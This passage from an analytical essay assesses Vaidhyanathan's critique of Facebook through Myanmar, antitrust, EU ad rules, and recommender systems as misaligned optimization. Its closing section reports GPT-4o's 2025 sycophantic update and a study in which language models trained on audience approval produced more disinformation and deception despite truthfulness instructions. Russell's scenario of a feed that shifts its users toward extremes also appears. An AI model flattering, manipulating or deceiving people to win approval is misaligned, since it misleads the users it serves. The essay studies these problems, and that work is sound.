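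Small average effects are also consistent with Vaidhyanathan's argument that harm happens at the margins. He said in Democracy Now!'s *A Threat to Global Democracy* (2018) that Trump's campaign had targeted certain voters in a few states, including Wisconsin, either to win them over or to discourage them from voting. Trump won Wisconsin by 22,748 votes. To account for that margin, advertisements that cut turnout by 1.9 points would have had to reach about 1.2 million people who would otherwise have voted for Clinton, most of her voters there. If the advertisements cut turnout by 17 points in a well-chosen group of these voters, reaching about 134,000 would have been enough.

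An average effect close to zero doesn't refute Vaidhyanathan, but the arithmetic doesn't show that advertisements decided Wisconsin either. The 2020 experiment tested for concentrated effects and found no sign that the advertisements influenced the votes of Black and Hispanic users, undecided voters or people who saw the most advertising, which is real evidence against him. However, most people had firm opinions in that election, and the advertising was mostly open campaigning. Covert efforts to keep people from voting could work differently. Even Budak and colleagues, who think many claims about misinformation are exaggerated, want to hold platforms accountable for what the most exposed users see, because they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest there.

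### Myanmar

The book's gravest accusation concerns Myanmar, where the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya from the country in 2017. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, Kissane puts Facebook's monthly users there at a little over 7 million in 2015 and at least 15 million in 2017, after a state-backed telecoms company launched Free Basics. Many of these users had never been online before, and for them Facebook was more or less the whole internet.

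In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. That October, The New York Times reported that as many as 700 people had worked on a military operation that spread hatred of the Rohingya through Facebook pages run under false identities, including fan pages for pop stars. Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

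It is harder to establish how much violence Facebook caused, and the UN mission asked for an independent investigation of that question. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, attacks forced more than 100,000 people, mostly Rohingya, from their homes. In 2017 the army also had its own soldiers, newspapers and television. It seems very likely that Facebook made the campaign easier and its audience larger, but no experiment can show whether the expulsions would have happened without it.

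Myanmar also supports the third premise less well than the book's American material does, because the army relied mainly on ordinary pages and posts. A ban on targeted advertising would have done little to stop its campaign. Myanmar is better evidence for the premise about scale.

### What should be done

Vaidhyanathan thinks that deleting one's account achieves nothing politically. He told ProMarket that Facebook keeps its records on people who leave and goes on tracking them, and that even 20 million departures in the United States would matter little to a company that was growing in India, Brazil and Nigeria. He thinks a boycott needs an organisation and a goal. He had suspended his own account for a few weeks because he wasn't enjoying it, but he refused to call that politics. "You and I have no influence as Facebook users," he said at Harvard Law School, though he thinks people do have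 influence as citizens.

Vaidhyanathan wants governments to separate Facebook from Instagram, WhatsApp and the virtual-reality company Oculus. Facebook would then have less data for targeting ads, and people tired of it could move to a real competitor. In 2018 he doubted that American antitrust action would happen in his lifetime, but the Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2020 to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

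The FTC lost its antitrust case against Meta in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the company does not hold a monopoly. Meta therefore does not have to sell Instagram or WhatsApp, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*. The judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The FTC appealed and was still pressing its case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta argues that posts from friends now make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports.

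TikTok's rise counts against Vaidhyanathan's view that serious competitors to Facebook were unlikely. It also raises a doubt about his proposal to separate Instagram from Facebook, because TikTok too competes for attention and sells targeted advertising, and an independent Instagram would probably do the same.

Data protection has made more progress, mainly in Europe. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements at children by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. A separate EU regulation, which took full effect in October 2025, requires explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political advertising online. Meta responded by ending political, electoral and social-issue advertising in the EU. This removes the private political messages that Vaidhyanathan feared, but it also takes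 away a cheap way for small parties and charities to advertise.

The United States still has no comparable federal law. Vaidhyanathan predicted that telecoms companies and newspapers would resist one, as would Facebook, because they depend on the same kind of tracking. The FTC has relied on settlements instead. Facebook promised in 2011 to protect users' privacy, and later agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that promise. Meta has since argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has authority over the later settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

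Vaidhyanathan's longest-term remedy is to rebuild the institutions that help people think together, such as libraries, schools and universities, along with publicly funded forums for debate. Sacasas argues that if the book's diagnosis is right, this programme will probably fail. Rebuilding institutions takes patience and shared norms, and Vaidhyanathan argues that Facebook weakens both. People whose habits come from social media are unlikely to create the institutions that would restrain it. Sacasas would like more people to leave Facebook, and compares those who do to the Amish, who give up technologies they think harm their community.

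Sacasas's objection is a good one to the plan for institutions, but a weaker one to the legal remedies. A law needs a majority in a legislature, and Vaidhyanathan says that Facebook is good at motivating people, so a movement against Facebook could organise on it. The objection also depends on how strong Vaidhyanathan's diagnosis is. If Facebook affects most people's attitudes as little as the experiments suggest, people are less trapped than Sacasas fears, but Vaidhyanathan's diagnosis is also weaker.

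Gorwa thinks the book is too fatalistic because governments and campaigners have restrained other global companies. His example is Nestlé, which changed how it marketed infant formula in poorer countries after more than a decade of research, a seven-year boycott and pressure from an international network of campaigners. He argues that Facebook has weaknesses too, since it employs relatively few people and depends on staying popular.

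The comparison with Nestlé gives hope that organised pressure can work, but Gorwa concedes that Nestlé's marketing practices weren't central to its business. Facebook, by contrast, gets nearly all of its revenue from targeted advertising. Gorwa also suggested in 2019 that advertising might have reached its peak, but Meta's revenue has since roughly tripled. The European rules are better evidence for his view, because they changed what Meta sells.

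Changes that Facebook made under public pressure, without a law requiring them, have been easier to reverse. Facebook launched a fact-checking programme with outside organisations in December 2016, after criticism of its part in that year's US presidential election. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with notes that users write and rate, a system it copied from X.

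## Facebook's feed as an early case of misaligned optimization

Vaidhyanathan thinks Facebook settled for engagement as a proxy for happiness because it could not measure happiness itself. He traces the ambition to measure happiness to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who wanted to judge actions by the total pleasure they produce. He told The Monkey Cage that Facebook had fallen under the influence of people who thought they could measure feelings and adjust a service to improve them.

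Misaligned optimization is the effective pursuit of an objective that differs from what designers, users or society want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes one way this can happen: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a long comment thread is a fair sign of an interesting post if nobody gains from the thread's length. When a ranking rewards long threads, posts that start quarrels rise, and publishers write more such posts. The number of comments is then a worse measure of how interesting a post is.

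Vaidhyanathan's example of the false vaccine post that spreads because people argue with it fits Goodhart's law well. But the comparison with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, comes mainly from others. His book is as much about a company and its users as about an algorithm. Sacasas quotes Vaidhyanathan's complaint that two things are wrong with Facebook, "how it works and how people use it", and only the first could be a case of misaligned optimization.

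### The recommender alignment problem

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines the recommender alignment problem as matching recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. One of its earliest examples is clickbait. Early recommender systems often promoted whatever people were most likely to click, which rewarded catchy headlines regardless of the articles' quality. Yahoo and Facebook then began to measure how long readers stayed on a page before coming back. Facebook later got better results by training software on examples that people had labelled as clickbait.

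Stray and colleagues argue that this approach is flawed because companies fix one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and the fix can cause another. Optimizing for time instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make an app more addictive. Facebook's 2018 ranking change seems to be an example. Stray and colleagues describe "meaningful social interactions" as an explicit proxy for well-being, so the formula that European parties blamed for negative campaigning was an attempt to improve on an earlier proxy.

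Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate what users value instead of choosing weights by hand. They applied their method to millions of Twitter users. They assumed that people who clicked "See less often" on a tweet did not value it, because that response has a fairly clear meaning. They then used the relationship between that response and other behaviour to estimate the chance that a user valued a tweet, given everything the user had done with it. A retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click.

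This is less arbitrary than awarding points for likes and comments, but it still depends on assumptions. Milli and colleagues assumed that tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were more valuable on average than random ones, which a critic of engagement ranking might dispute. The method also estimates a tweet's value only to the person reading it, and someone who enjoys a false story won't ask to see less of it.

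*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses a small simulation to show how engagement can rise without people getting what they want. Simulated users either cooperate with their neighbours in a network or cheat them, and those with a cheating neighbour can ask for a replacement. Engagement is the number of replacements, so recommending more cheats produces the most engagement. Systems trained to maximize engagement generally left the simulated society worse off than systems trained to spread cooperation. The simulation's design makes this result likely, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about Facebook.

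### Could a feed change its users?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the more alarming argument that a system can get more clicks by changing its users as well as by learning what they like. Russell thinks people with extreme political views click more predictably, so a system that gradually moved its users towards the extremes would collect more clicks later. It could learn to do this by trial and error, without anyone intending it and without any concept of politics. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell said that hundreds of nudges a day can change people's beliefs and preferences a great deal.

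Russell's argument works for a system that engineers reward for clicks over months. It works much less well for the kind of formula Facebook has used to score posts, which doesn't include how the user might change by next month. Such a formula could still make people more extreme, but only as a side effect. Facebook has also used methods closer to what Russell has in mind. In 2018 its engineers described using reinforcement learning, which can reward a system for the later results of its decisions, to choose which notifications to send. Engineers who keep whichever version of a feed holds users longest may also unknowingly select for the same effect.

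There is little evidence that this has happened. The experiment on X in which the algorithmic feed made some users more conservative shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that the users became more predictable or that the system gained clicks from the change. Russell nevertheless counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such algorithms, which goes far beyond what anyone has measured.

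Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out Russell's remedy. He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. A feed built this way would treat a click as weak evidence of what a user prefers instead of as the goal. But it would still need a good theory of how behaviour relates to preferences, since Facebook went wrong by reading too much into behaviour.

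### How much value can engagement miss?

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) gives a less sinister reason why engagement is a poor proxy: a click counts the same however much the user enjoys the item.

1. On each visit, the system shows a user two items, and the user picks one or neither. Picking neither is worth 0 on average. A popular item is worth 1 to everybody. A niche item is worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans. Random variation affects every choice, so people sometimes pick things they usually like less.
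2. The average value of a niche item across all users is zero, so the rarer the fans are, the more each one must enjoy it. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that person.
3. A system that shows two popular items gets a pick on 84.5 per cent of visits. If it replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure for people who aren't fans falls to 75.5 per cent. When fans are rare enough, the way to maximize engagement is never to show niche items. The system then never finds out who the fans are.
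4. The alternative is to begin with one item of each type. Users who pick the niche item go on seeing both types. Once a user passes it over, the system concludes that this person is probably not a fan and shows only popular items from then on.

Most people who aren't fans see a niche item only once, so trying it on them loses little engagement. If each visit counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the correction lowers total engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises total value to users by 53.4 per cent. If only the current visit counts, it lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises value to users by 29.3 per cent, so the loss of engagement is large mainly for a short-sighted company.

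These striking numbers depend heavily on the second step. Almost the whole gain goes to the fans, while everyone else loses slightly. The conflict also disappears if fans are a little more common, because the model's formulas imply that, with the same settings, the trial would increase engagement too if more than about one user in 160 were a fan. A company that wanted only engagement would then run it. The model is a good demonstration that engagement can fail to reflect how much people care about something. But it includes no hostile posts or harm to bystanders, so it can't show that Facebook could have had a more civil feed by giving up 0.12 per cent of its engagement.

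### Would users have quit?

Vaidhyanathan told The Monkey Cage that Facebook's engineers got their casino-like design from Stanford researchers who promoted games as a way to make products "sticky". He added that Facebook makes people a little anxious when they stay away.

This is hard to reconcile with Vaidhyanathan's inference that Facebook must be good for individuals because they haven't quit. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, the idea that what people do shows what they want. Engagement ranking relies on the same assumption. Vaidhyanathan criticizes Facebook for treating clicks as a sign of happiness, but he treats continued membership in much the same way.

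Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when the assumption fails. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each post, the thoughtful self may or may not want to see more. But if the post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one regardless. Only the thoughtful self's interests count as the user's real interests, which gives this formula:

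net benefit of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of a post while the thoughtful self is still interested, W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, q is the chance that the thoughtful self wants to continue after a post, and p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. The first part of the formula is the benefit from the posts the user wanted to see, and the second is the loss from scrolling on after those posts.

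Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user then wants to see ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform can change only p.

| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As posts become harder to resist, engagement rises and the user's benefit falls, until the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when posts change only in how hard they are to resist, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. If posts that are harder to resist are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit rise together at first. Benefit then starts to fall while engagement keeps rising, and a platform that measures only how long people stay can't tell when this happens.

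So a weak version of Vaidhyanathan's inference holds. In this model, users who stay are no worse off than if they quit, but they may gain nothing. Even that result assumes they correctly predict how long they will scroll and how much they will regret it, which seems optimistic for a product that Vaidhyanathan compares to a casino.

Another weakness of his inference is that someone who quits alone leaves everybody else behind. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in experiments on American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). According to their 2026 summary for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media*, TikTok users would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access while others were using it, but the same users would pay an average of $24 to switch TikTok off for everyone on campus, themselves included. The results for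 Instagram were similar.

When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished everyone would lose, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which is similar to the anxiety in Vaidhyanathan's casino comparison. A student with this fear is right not to quit alone, but would be better off if the platform didn't exist. The experiment didn't cover Facebook, and students on one campus probably depend on the same apps more than most Facebook users do. But it shows that people continuing to use a social network is poor evidence that the network is good for them.

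None of this addresses Vaidhyanathan's main complaint, which concerns Facebook's users as citizens rather than as customers. A feed could give all its users exactly what they wanted on reflection and still be bad for deliberation, as suggested by the one-sided timeline built from what Twitter users said they wanted.

### The firm or the machine?

One objection to the comparison is that nothing was misaligned. Facebook sells advertising, engagement brings in advertising revenue, and the ranking raised engagement. The software did what Facebook wanted, and calling the result a technical failure excuses the company. Naughton's review of the book comes close to this objection when it attributes the damage to a business model working as designed.

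Vaidhyanathan takes Zuckerberg to be sincere, so he accepts the usual reply that Facebook's leaders wanted revenue but didn't want hatred or false news. He doesn't think their intentions matter much, though. Sacasas quotes Vaidhyanathan's charge that Zuckerberg explains Facebook by what he intended it to do, when he should look at what it does.

If the ranking was just a bad proxy, Facebook should correct it once someone has shown the problem. If profit was the reason, it should correct the ranking only when doing so would barely reduce profit. Facebook's record fits the profit explanation better, since it stopped rewarding the angry emoji with no visible loss but would not accept a related fix that led to many fewer interactions.

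But the emoji is also evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Giving it extra weight spread misinformation and apparently earned Facebook nothing, which a badly chosen proxy explains better than greed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model is another reason for caution, because in it a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy still harms them.

Both readings are probably right about different periods. The extra reach of angry posts began as an accident of the formula, but leaving the formula alone after Facebook's own data scientists had reported the effect was a decision. The computer scientist Danny Hillis has compared uncontrolled AI systems to companies that maximize profit at humanity's expense. On his view a company can also be a misaligned optimizer, with profit as its proxy, so he would see less difference between the accident and the decision.

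If the objective is at fault, engineers can correct it within the existing company. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they saw over the past month and asking how happy they are with it. But if the firm itself is at fault, a better objective will last only while it costs the firm little, and the remedy has to come from outside, through measures such as data protection or a break-up. Live tests give some support to each view. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, alternative rankings slightly reduced use of Facebook but increased use of X, so X might adopt such a ranking willingly, while Facebook might need a law to make it do so.

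Changing the business model would not remove the need for a better objective, though. A charity that ran a social network would still have to choose among far more posts than anyone could read. It would know what people clicked on but would have to guess what was good for them.

### Language models trained on approval

Companies that train language models on people's reactions have run into a similar problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began to withdraw the update after three days.

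OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and reports that OpenAI had disregarded warnings from expert testers. A thumbs-up resembles a like on Facebook. It is useful evidence that an answer was good, but people also give it to answers that merely please them. OpenAI corrected the mistake much faster than Facebook did, perhaps because users could see the flattery in their own conversations, while no single Facebook user could see what the ranking was doing to public debate.

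Facebook's ranking could only choose among posts that already existed, whereas a language model can write whatever its audience rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University had language models write competing sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, then trained the models on the reactions of a simulated audience. In the results they highlight, a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, and a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing.

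This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audience consisted of language models playing voters, customers and readers, so the percentages may be quite different with people. Human readers might punish a lie that a simulated reader lets pass, although the history of the false vaccine post suggests they might not.
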